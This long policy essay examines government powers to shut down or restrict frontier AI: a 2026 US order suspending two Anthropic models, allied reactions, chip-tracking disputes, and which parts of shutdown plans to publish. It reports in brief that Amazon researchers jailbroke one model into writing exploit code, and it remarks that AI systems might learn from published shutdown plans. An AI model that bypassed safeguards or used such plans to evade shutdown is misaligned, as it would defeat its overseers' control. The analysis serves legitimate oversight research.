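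The pauses fit this pattern less well. OpenAI paused in August and September after its models had misbehaved, and neither company has said that it paused because the other had promised to. Anthropic's earlier experience also counts against the pattern. It kept a public pause commitment for more than two years, then dropped it partly because the industry hadn't reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for.

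Amodei argues that good practices spread through hiring. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that recruits may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, and that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing itself. Hiring may spread practices that are easy to adopt, but a long pause is harder to spread this way because many of the same recruits want to work on the best models.

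In the example with invented numbers, a rival's rule helps only if it raises r, the chance that the rival will stop. A rule that has a clause about competitors but no numerical threshold and no inspector raises r very little. A pause that others can observe should raise r more, just as hostile acts in Berlin impressed American officials more than Soviet words did.

American companies also worry that Chinese developers would ignore any limit. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would have about six months' less American work to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. The estimate is uncertain, and it supports a delay only if all the leading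 American companies take part. If OpenAI paused alone, Chinese developers could still learn from Anthropic, and Anthropic could take OpenAI's customers.

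## How have governments reacted to an off switch held by another country?

In June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a private letter, and within hours people in every country lost access to two of the company's models. It was the first time the government had used an export control order against an AI company, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. By contrast, when OpenAI paused its own training runs in August, its customers kept the models they already had.

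The episode is the best evidence so far of how governments react when they learn that another country can switch off AI they depend on. Two hardware cases are useful comparisons. US legislators have openly proposed location checks for AI chips, and US officials have reportedly hidden trackers in chip shipments.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was released for general use.

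Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

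Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

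The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It later found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the one exploit, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

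Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but some of the officials involved also came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*. The government may therefore have shut down two models over something people could already do with a rival's product.

### What is an is-informed letter?

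The order was an is-informed letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs an export licence. It binds only the company that receives it, unlike ordinary export rules, which are public and apply to everyone. The department regularly sends these letters to chipmakers about particular Chinese customers, and they often come before a wider public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner.

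The department did not publish the letter or its reasons at the time, but by the end of June lawyers knew the letter's two legal grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets them out. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

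Both grounds were doubtful. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or treated using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

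A developer that had read the government's published policy carefully would therefore have thought this order very unlikely. That is worse than having no published policy, because the developer would have planned around the wrong policy. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

### How it ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let more than 100 trusted partners, made up of American companies and federal agencies, use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

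Under Lutnick's terms, Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, under which the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Because "circumstances" could mean almost anything, Anthropic had little assurance that it could keep the models it had regained.

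Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It trained a new classifier (an automated filter that screens requests) that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

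Nobody outside the government can tell which of these steps mattered, if any. Rinehart (2026) argues in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* that frontier models now have to satisfy "standards devised in secret". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a written review process to replace case-by-case decisions.

Anthropic has started drafting part of one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Under its proposal, developers would score a jailbreak on four questions:

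- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first question. Officials could adopt the scale as a trigger, but at present it only guides how developers respond. The companies that developed it would also rather not have their models recalled.

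The order may have affected at least one other developer. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, after showing officials what the model could do. Chief executive Sam Altman said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused, but it might have agreed anyway, because President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June setting up voluntary government reviews of new models.

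Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports the security researcher Peter Girnus's remark that if a company keeps presenting its product as a weapon, some government will eventually believe it. Developers that draw this unwelcome lesson will publish less about what their models can do.

### What foreign leaders said

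European politicians were furious and unusually united. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate for the French presidency, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". The far-right leader Jordan Bardella urged support for Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known AI developer. On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesperson said the order further illustrated the need for technological sovereignty, meaning control over the technology a country depends on.

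In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it. People were presumably alarmed that they could lose a model they had used for years.

The order came just before the G7 leaders met in Evian, France. The other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" at the unequal access, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). President Emmanuel Macron sought a way round the ban at the summit, discussing with Amodei and other executives how allies might get advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

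The executives sympathised with him. But the summit did not settle how American and Chinese AI should operate in other members' jurisdictions, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026). The G7 Research Group judged that the other members wanted both sovereignty and cooperation, and showed no sign of accepting a trade-off between them.

Security experts objected because the order also took models like Mythos 5 away from defenders, who use them to find holes in their own systems before attackers do. More than 80 experts, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order and to enforce its rules "transparently and fairly".

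The US government also dislikes depending on someone else's off switch. A presidential memorandum released a week before the order directed national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable an AI system they rely on. Just Security points out that the government then did to its allies what the memorandum was meant to stop others doing to the United States.

### What they spent

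The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, responded within three days. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for European computing power, European frontier research and an effort to attract engineers from abroad. Other officials and politicians made similar proposals throughout the summer, but funding has come more slowly.

Europe was already worried about an American off switch before anyone had used or announced one. The European Commission announced the EU's largest plan, the European Technological Sovereignty Package, nine days before the order. The package aims for about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and software over ten years, though the Commission hadn't confirmed where the money would come from. One of its laws is meant to ensure that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public services, and it is aimed at American suppliers, according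 to German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

Concern about the order lasted at least until December. In an October newspaper column, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, cited the June cut-off and complained that "Nobody asked our opinion" (ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*). EU leaders arranged to discuss AI sovereignty in Dublin on 13 November, with Mensch attending (Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week*, 2026). On 4 December the vice-president of the European Central Bank, Boris Vujčić, cited the cut-off as an example of the danger of relying on foreign suppliers.

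But five days after the Dublin summit, 59 European founders and scientists were still asking for a dedicated AI budget. They warned that anything left out of the EU's 2028–2034 budget would not exist before 2035, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). Gupta (2026) points out in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* that a planned €50 billion fund for technology companies depends on private money that the EU can't command.

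| European measure | Money | Link to the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Technological Sovereignty Package | About €422 billion sought over ten years, financing unconfirmed in June | None; it came nine days earlier |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion planned, dependent on private investors | Unclear |
| "Choose Europe for Science" | Raised from €500 million to €1.85 billion | Weak; it pays for research in general |
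| Dedicated AI budget for 2028–2034 | No figure yet | The EU was still negotiating its budget in November |

Replacing American AI would be extremely expensive. Europe has between 1 and 2 gigawatts of AI computing capacity, less than 5 per cent of the world's total, according to a report for the Commission described in Al Bayan's *قيود التصدير الأمريكية تشعل سباق السيادة التكنولوجية بأوروبا* (2026). The report, by the EU's envoy for industrial AI, recommends 36 gigawatts by 2030, at least 18 times today's capacity.

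Estimates of the cost of sovereignty also vary a lot. The Commission estimates that its AI and cloud bill would cost up to €18 billion. Research for CCIA Europe, a trade body that mostly represents American companies, puts the cost at €115 billion over ten years. CCIA Europe's members would lose business if the bill passed, so its estimate is probably near the top of the plausible range.

Some cheaper measures would do little to protect against an off switch. The European Central Bank now requires all data in its AI systems to stay within the EU. This protects the data from foreign authorities, but an American model would stop working just as quickly if the US cut off access.

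### Why most companies stayed

European companies seem to have been much calmer than European politicians. Most continued to choose AI suppliers on performance and price, according to analysts interviewed for Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Siemens and Renault were using a mix of American, European and Chinese models, which limits the damage if they lose access to one.

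This evidence is weak because it consists mostly of analysts' opinions gathered while the models were still offline, with no figures on what anyone bought afterwards. Siemens and Renault had also presumably begun using a mix of suppliers before June. Still, an example with invented numbers shows why the behaviour makes sense.

Suppose an American model is worth 10 units a year more to a company than the best local one, and that losing it suddenly would cost 20. Switching to the local model is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 10/20, or 50%. A backup that costs 2 a year and reduces the damage from 20 to 5 is worth buying once the chance is above 2/15, or about 13%. If the June order raised the company's estimate from 5% to 20%, the company would buy a backup and stay with its American supplier.

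A government has more to lose than a company. If it fears that a cut-off during a war would mean a loss of 200, switching suppliers is better than doing nothing whenever the chance of a cut-off is above 0.05. So ministers can reasonably want independence from suppliers that their country's companies reasonably keep. A foreign off switch may also drive away armies and intelligence agencies long before it drives away ordinary customers.

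### Was it a kill switch against Europe?

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that European politicians misread the order, and that American officials wanted the two models offline for everyone, including Americans. The officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily for all users, and they seemed content when Anthropic disabled both models everywhere.

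On this view, the order singled out foreigners because the government had no other quick way to act. Export law can restrict what a foreigner receives, even inside the United States, but it doesn't obviously cover an American using an American model at home. Christakis considers other powers, but emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things, and no agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can recall a drug.

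Christakis still criticises how the government acted. Under the order's wording, an American criminal could have kept using the models, but a French engineer protecting a hospital could not. He also objects to the secrecy, the lack of any warning to allies and a reported 90-minute ultimatum.

His account of the motive is persuasive for 12 June, but it fits the reopening less well. The government began to restore access on 26 June, starting with American organisations. Anthropic had itself launched Mythos with a small group of partners, so a staged return wasn't strange, and the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees. But foreign partners had to wait, so an order that wasn't aimed at Europe could still delay European access. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only three months later, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model,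 months later* (2026).

If Christakis is right, a published domestic power might have caused less offence abroad. Under a law like the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could have suspended the models for everyone without mentioning nationality. Europeans would still have lost access, but with less reason to think officials had targeted them.

### Was secrecy to blame?

With the June order, the government kept its reasons secret, gave almost no notice and based the restriction on nationality. Any one of these might have angered allies, so this case alone can't prove that secret plans destabilise.

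The complaints suggest that a published plan would have satisfied some critics more than others. The French candidates talked mainly about dependence and said little about the letter's legal basis. A published American plan to cut off allies in an emergency would have confirmed that dependence, and might have alarmed them just as much, perhaps for longer. Anthropic, OpenAI and the security experts instead complained about the process, and a published procedure would have answered many of their objections. Consistent with this, Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe models, provided that the process is clear and fair.

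OpenAI's limited release on 26 June is a partial comparison. The government again restricted a frontier model to chosen partners, but OpenAI announced the restriction itself and expected it to be short, and existing users lost nothing. There seems to have been much less outrage, which suggests that surprise and loss mattered a great deal in the first case. But people may already have voiced most of their outrage by then, and OpenAI also had a better relationship with the administration.

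One harm from the silence is easier to trace. The department gave no public reason, so people supplied their own. Some thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Others thought it was attacking Europe. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). This assurance was useful, but it came from someone who had publicly attacked Anthropic.

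### China and the switch Nvidia denied

Chips raised the same fear a year earlier, and in that case American legislators had made their plans public. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton and eight other legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, another proposal that spring would have added boot restrictions, which stop a chip from starting up.

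These are different powers, although people often confuse them. A location check only produces information. One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in Beijing. A boot restriction or a remote off switch, on the other hand, lets somebody else decide whether the chip works at all.

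At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. According to a news report reposted by aggregoctt, the regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down. No law required either feature, and nobody has produced evidence that the H20 had either. The American proposals were apparently enough to make the accusation plausible.

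Nvidia replied with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post in English and Chinese. The company denied that its chips had any such controls and argued that they never should. It said a hidden off switch would be a single point of failure that hackers or a hostile state could find and use. Its example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 and that let officials read the encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and people trusted it less because officials had access. Nvidia accepted software for monitoring chips, as long as customers knew about it and agreed.

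The security argument is sound, but a denial can't do much to reassure a suspicious government, because a company with a secret switch would also deny having one. Nvidia also wanted China to keep buying and the US Congress to drop its proposals, and the post served both aims.

China became less willing to buy Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, and Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese chips. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

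Fear of an off switch is only one possible reason. China had wanted its own chip industry for years, and American export controls had already made Nvidia an unreliable supplier. The summons also gave Chinese officials leverage in trade talks and a respectable reason to favour local companies. Open discussion of an off switch probably strengthened a policy China already had, much as the June order strengthened existing policy in Europe.

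### Trackers in the boxes

Soon after Nvidia's denial, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. Two people with direct knowledge of the practice said the authorities chose shipments they thought were likely to end up in China illegally (The Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Officials have tracked other restricted goods, such as aircraft parts, in this way for decades.

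Most of the trackers were in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Nvidia said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products, and Dell said it knew of no such government programme. Both statements could be true if officials added the trackers during shipping.

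Hidden trackers are meant to catch smugglers, so they work best when smugglers don't know they are there. Word was already getting out, as one person in the trade had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers. Once the practice was public, smugglers had to search every box or risk leading investigators to the buyer, which may have deterred some of them. The authorities had not published anything to create this risk, and they still hadn't revealed which shipments they were tracking.

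For Chinese officials, however, the report was evidence that the United States did hide devices in AI hardware. A tracker in a cardboard box can't switch off a chip, and the trackers were placed only in shipments under investigation, but a government that already doubted Nvidia's word was unlikely to give those facts much weight. Chinese officials later warned Nvidia against adding tracking features to its chips, according to Vietnam Star. How much the hidden trackers contributed to that warning is unknown.

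### The Chip Security Act

American companies disliked official tracking almost as much as China did. A House committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and the same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's engineers and representatives were more positive in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that they had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. This is Foster's recollection, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

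On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States, companies that rent out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can show American auditors where a customer's chips are. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it only reads data from the servers, and the code that runs on customers' machines is open for anyone to inspect. A foreign customer can therefore check that this software contains no off switch instead of relying on Nvidia's word. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start.

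The Act is close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. His was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it hadn't voted on this one by 4 December.

The March version of the bill requires a "chip security mechanism" and lets the Commerce Department choose software, hardware or periodic inspections of the buildings where the chips are supposed to be. It also requires the department to study further safeguards, which a Chinese reader could take as a hint that off switches may come later.

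The blogger Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections could be easy to evade, because an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive. The same version of the bill gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which would apply only to chips exported from then on. Smugglers would therefore presumably have until late 2027 to buy chips that don't have to be traceable.

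## Which parts of a plan are better published, and which kept confidential?

A government can publish some of the five parts of a plan to stop frontier AI (legal authority, trigger, procedure, means and targets) and keep others confidential. For example, it can announce that it will inspect data centres without giving the dates. Nobody has tested how AI developers respond to different choices about what to publish. The nearest evidence comes from military secrets, a secret plan for cutting off mobile phones, and banks.

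### Legal authority

The legal authority is the easiest part to publish. Developers can read the law and plan around it, courts can hold officials to it, and a rival state can't disable a statute by knowing about it. Much of the anger over the June order against Anthropic came from people who couldn't tell which power the government was using.

Publishing a plan shows developers where its gaps are. Anyone who reads the AI Kill Switch Act can see that it wouldn't cover a model that its developer never offers to outsiders. But legislators can also see the gap and close it.

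Officials may also want to keep an unusual legal argument confidential, so that companies can't lobby against it or challenge it in court beforehand. This is risky, because a judge might reject the argument when the government needs it.

### Triggers

A developer can't stay within a limit it doesn't know about. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. Under this framework, a developer adds protection and oversight when its model nears a "yellow line", and may have to restrict further development or release if the model crosses a "red line". The European Union's code of practice asks companies to define at least one level of capability that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might pass their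 highest level, which gives officials time to prepare.

The main argument against publishing a trigger is that companies will design systems to fit just under it, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. Published test questions are especially easy to exploit because a developer can train its model on them, and the score then no longer measures what the model can do. Universities publish the syllabus but keep the exam paper secret. Officials could likewise publish the capability that worries them and the score that would activate the trigger, but keep the questions confidential.

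If the AI project is foreign, a government would also want to hide how it would detect a breach of the published limit, because revealing that could expose its spies. The rival would then know the limit but not how well anyone could detect a breach.

Reporting deadlines should be published, because a company can't meet a deadline it doesn't know about. California's SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

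### Procedure, and the secret plan to cut off phones

Publishing the procedure for ordering a shutdown lets a company check that an order is genuine, practise obeying it and challenge a mistake. But an impostor could study the procedure too, and a false order to shut down a widely used model might do as much damage as a real one.

The US government used this argument to defend the nearest precedent for a secret AI shutdown plan, Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303). SOP 303 is a protocol for cutting off mobile networks in a crisis, for example to stop someone from setting off a bomb by phone. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from a lawsuit over its release, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2015.

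After the London bombings of July 2005, a presidential advisory committee called for a single process for shutting down phone service, and federal officials approved one, SOP 303, the following March. A state's homeland security adviser or an official at the Department of Homeland Security decides to cut service. A coordinating centre in the department then asks that person a fixed series of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, confirms that the request is genuine and notifies the phone companies. It restores service in a similar way. The committee had outlined this process in a public report, but the department kept the questions and the detailed instructions secret.

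In July 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) requested the full text of SOP 303 under the Freedom of Information Act. The department replied that it couldn't find any such document. After EPIC appealed, the department searched again, found it and blacked out almost everything except one descriptive sentence, some headings and the title of an appendix. EPIC sued in February 2013.

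The department relied on two exemptions in the Act. One covers techniques for law enforcement investigations or prosecutions. The other covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger "the life or physical safety of any individual".

In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments. He reasoned that preventing an explosion isn't an investigation, and that the department hadn't identified precisely enough who was in danger. The department had pointed to anyone near a hypothetical bomb, which could mean any of roughly 300 million Americans. Boasberg accepted that somebody might misuse the document, but said the department could classify it or ask Congress for a new exemption. He suspended his order to release it so that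 the government could appeal.

The D.C. Circuit reversed his decision in February 2015. The judges read "any individual" to mean anyone, since nobody can know in advance who will be near a bomb. They accepted a department official's sworn statement that people who had read the procedure could impersonate the officials who verify a shutdown. They also accepted that the department would find it hard to classify a document it had to share with state officials and phone companies.

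The appeals judges sent the case back so that Boasberg could decide whether any parts were safe to release, and the department produced a fuller version that July. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

### The civil-liberties objection

EPIC traces the public interest in shutdown powers to August 2011, when Bay Area Rapid Transit officials in San Francisco cut mobile service in four stations for three hours, disrupting a planned protest over a fatal shooting by a transit officer. EPIC doesn't say that the officials followed SOP 303. But if the questions in a shutdown protocol are secret, the public can't tell whether they would stop officials from using it against a protest.

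EPIC also argued that the appeals ruling let agencies keep records secret much more broadly than the classification system does, with none of its safeguards. It pointed out that safety arguments can favour disclosure too. Phone shutdowns stop people from calling ambulances, and the Federal Communications Commission had warned that the shutdowns are themselves dangerous.

Both objections apply to AI. The Department of Homeland Security, which wrote SOP 303, would also issue orders under the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would protect what companies submit but apparently not the department's own playbook, so a request for the playbook could revive the same dispute. The exemption requires a danger to someone's safety, so the government would have a good chance of keeping much of the playbook secret if it dealt with threats to life, but a harder case if it mostly concerned economic damage.

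The courts decided what the government may withhold, but not whether secrecy made SOP 303 safer. The department gave them a prediction about impostors but no example of one.

### Secret designs and secret keys

Security engineers have long distrusted systems that are safe only while nobody understands them. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured it, provided the key stayed secret. Engineers now apply the idea to security in general. People can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a design may take years. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find and report its mistakes.

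By this standard, the government's reason for hiding SOP 303 also points to a weakness in the protocol. If reading the document would help someone pose as an official, the protocol's security depended partly on people not having read it. Yet state officials and national phone companies needed to use it. Having so many readers made the document hard to classify, as the department said, and also likely to leak. The appeals judges still had good reason not to force its release, because the department might have needed time to build something better.

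An AI shutdown procedure could follow Kerckhoffs's principle from the start. Officials would publish who can issue an order, what evidence they need, how a company confirms the order and how it appeals. They would keep the codes, contact details and names of the people on duty confidential. A company could then be sure an order was real even if everyone knew the rules.

The principle works for systems that the defender owns and can repair. A cyberattack on somebody else's system often depends on a flaw the owner doesn't know about, so the attacker can't publish the method and still expect it to work.

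### Means

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) ask when a state should show its rivals a secret military capability. Showing it may deter rivals or impress allies, but may also help rivals counter it. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that the rival could respond effectively.

A rough formula makes the trade-off clearer. Let D be what the government gains in deterrence by revealing a means of stopping AI, and V what that means would be worth in an emergency. Let c be the chance that the target counters it after learning about it, and s the share of its value that a substitute would preserve. Revealing it is worthwhile when

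D > c × (1 − s) × V

The table uses invented numbers, with D = 3 and V = 10 throughout.

| Means | Chance the target counters it (c) | Share a substitute preserves (s) | Expected loss from revealing it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order to a developer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Reveal |
| Cut in computing power by a supplier | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | Reveal |
| Cyberattack through an unknown flaw | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | Conceal |

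*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes cases from the Cold War. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to regain part of that ability.

In 1983, by contrast, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence messages. The interception technique was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist the expensive changes needed to defeat it. The administration could therefore prove that Moscow was lying about the airliner without giving up much.

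Cyberattacks are the hardest means to use as a threat. If a government only claims it can carry one out, the rival may not believe it, and if it demonstrates the attack, the rival can fix the flaw the attack exploited.

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) examines how secret cyber capabilities could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. If one state has secretly gained the ability to disrupt its rival's nuclear command system, it grows bolder because it expects to win. The rival doesn't know that anything has changed, so it doesn't back down, and war becomes more likely. The same could happen if a state had secret access to a rival's AI data centres, although losing a training run is far less serious than losing control of nuclear weapons.

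Governments can sometimes reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical details. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Green and Long say only that the disclosure may have helped deterrence, and parts of the story rely on the recollections of someone who helped run the deception.

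Officials could give an honest demonstration by shutting down a government-owned AI test system in front of invited developers. The developers would see that the shutdown took, say, ten minutes, but would not learn every step.

Vague hints are less reliable. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models a defender that sends deliberately unclear signals about its ability to retaliate against hackers. The signals deter attacks in some outcomes, but in another they lead to more attacks, even though the defender still ends up better off. That second result should worry a government that wants fewer crossings of a red line.

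Even a useful deception may suit one audience and not another. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken notes that a state can reveal just enough about a weapon to make competitors spend money on defences they don't need. That helps against a military rival, but a government that did the same to a domestic developer would be encouraging it to waste money it could spend on safety.

Complete secrecy also makes a method of shutting down or restricting AI less reliable. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, warns that a weapon nobody can practise with under realistic conditions tends to perform badly and may not work at all. The same is probably true of an emergency cut-off that only three officials know about. But AI systems might also learn from published plans, which is another reason to leave out technical detail.

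### Targets

Officials have little reason to publish a list of the data centres and models they have prepared to shut down. The list would show attackers which buildings matter most and might scare off customers of every company on it. When the US Nuclear Posture Review leaked in 2002, its list of countries that were possible nuclear targets caused much of the diplomatic damage.

But those who aren't on the list need some reassurance. The government can publish the kinds of system it might stop and the kinds it won't, such as small models or machines that keep patients alive. It can also privately tell each likely target that it is on the list. A company that knows this can prepare to comply, whereas one that finds out during an emergency may lose hours working out whom to call.

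Rival states can exchange lists of protected sites without publishing them. In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they swap lists of these facilities every January. Each country decides which of its facilities to list, and the lists stay confidential. The exchange has continued through several crises, though this doesn't prove that the lists are complete or that they have prevented an attack. Governments could similarly promise not to attack AI data centres that both sides consider harmless.

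### How banks plan for their own failure

Large American banks already write plans with public and confidential sections. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires them to write resolution plans, or living wills, explaining how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. The public section describes the bank's main businesses and its general strategy. The confidential section contains details that competitors could exploit or that might alarm creditors. Regulators read both and announce whether they find serious faults. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the largest banks.

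Investors seem to have noticed the requirement to file plans. In *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018), the economists Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina estimated that it raised a bank's annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points. They compared banks that had to file plans with a weighted combination of other banks chosen to resemble them. They argue that investors became less confident of a government bailout and so wanted a higher return for the risk.

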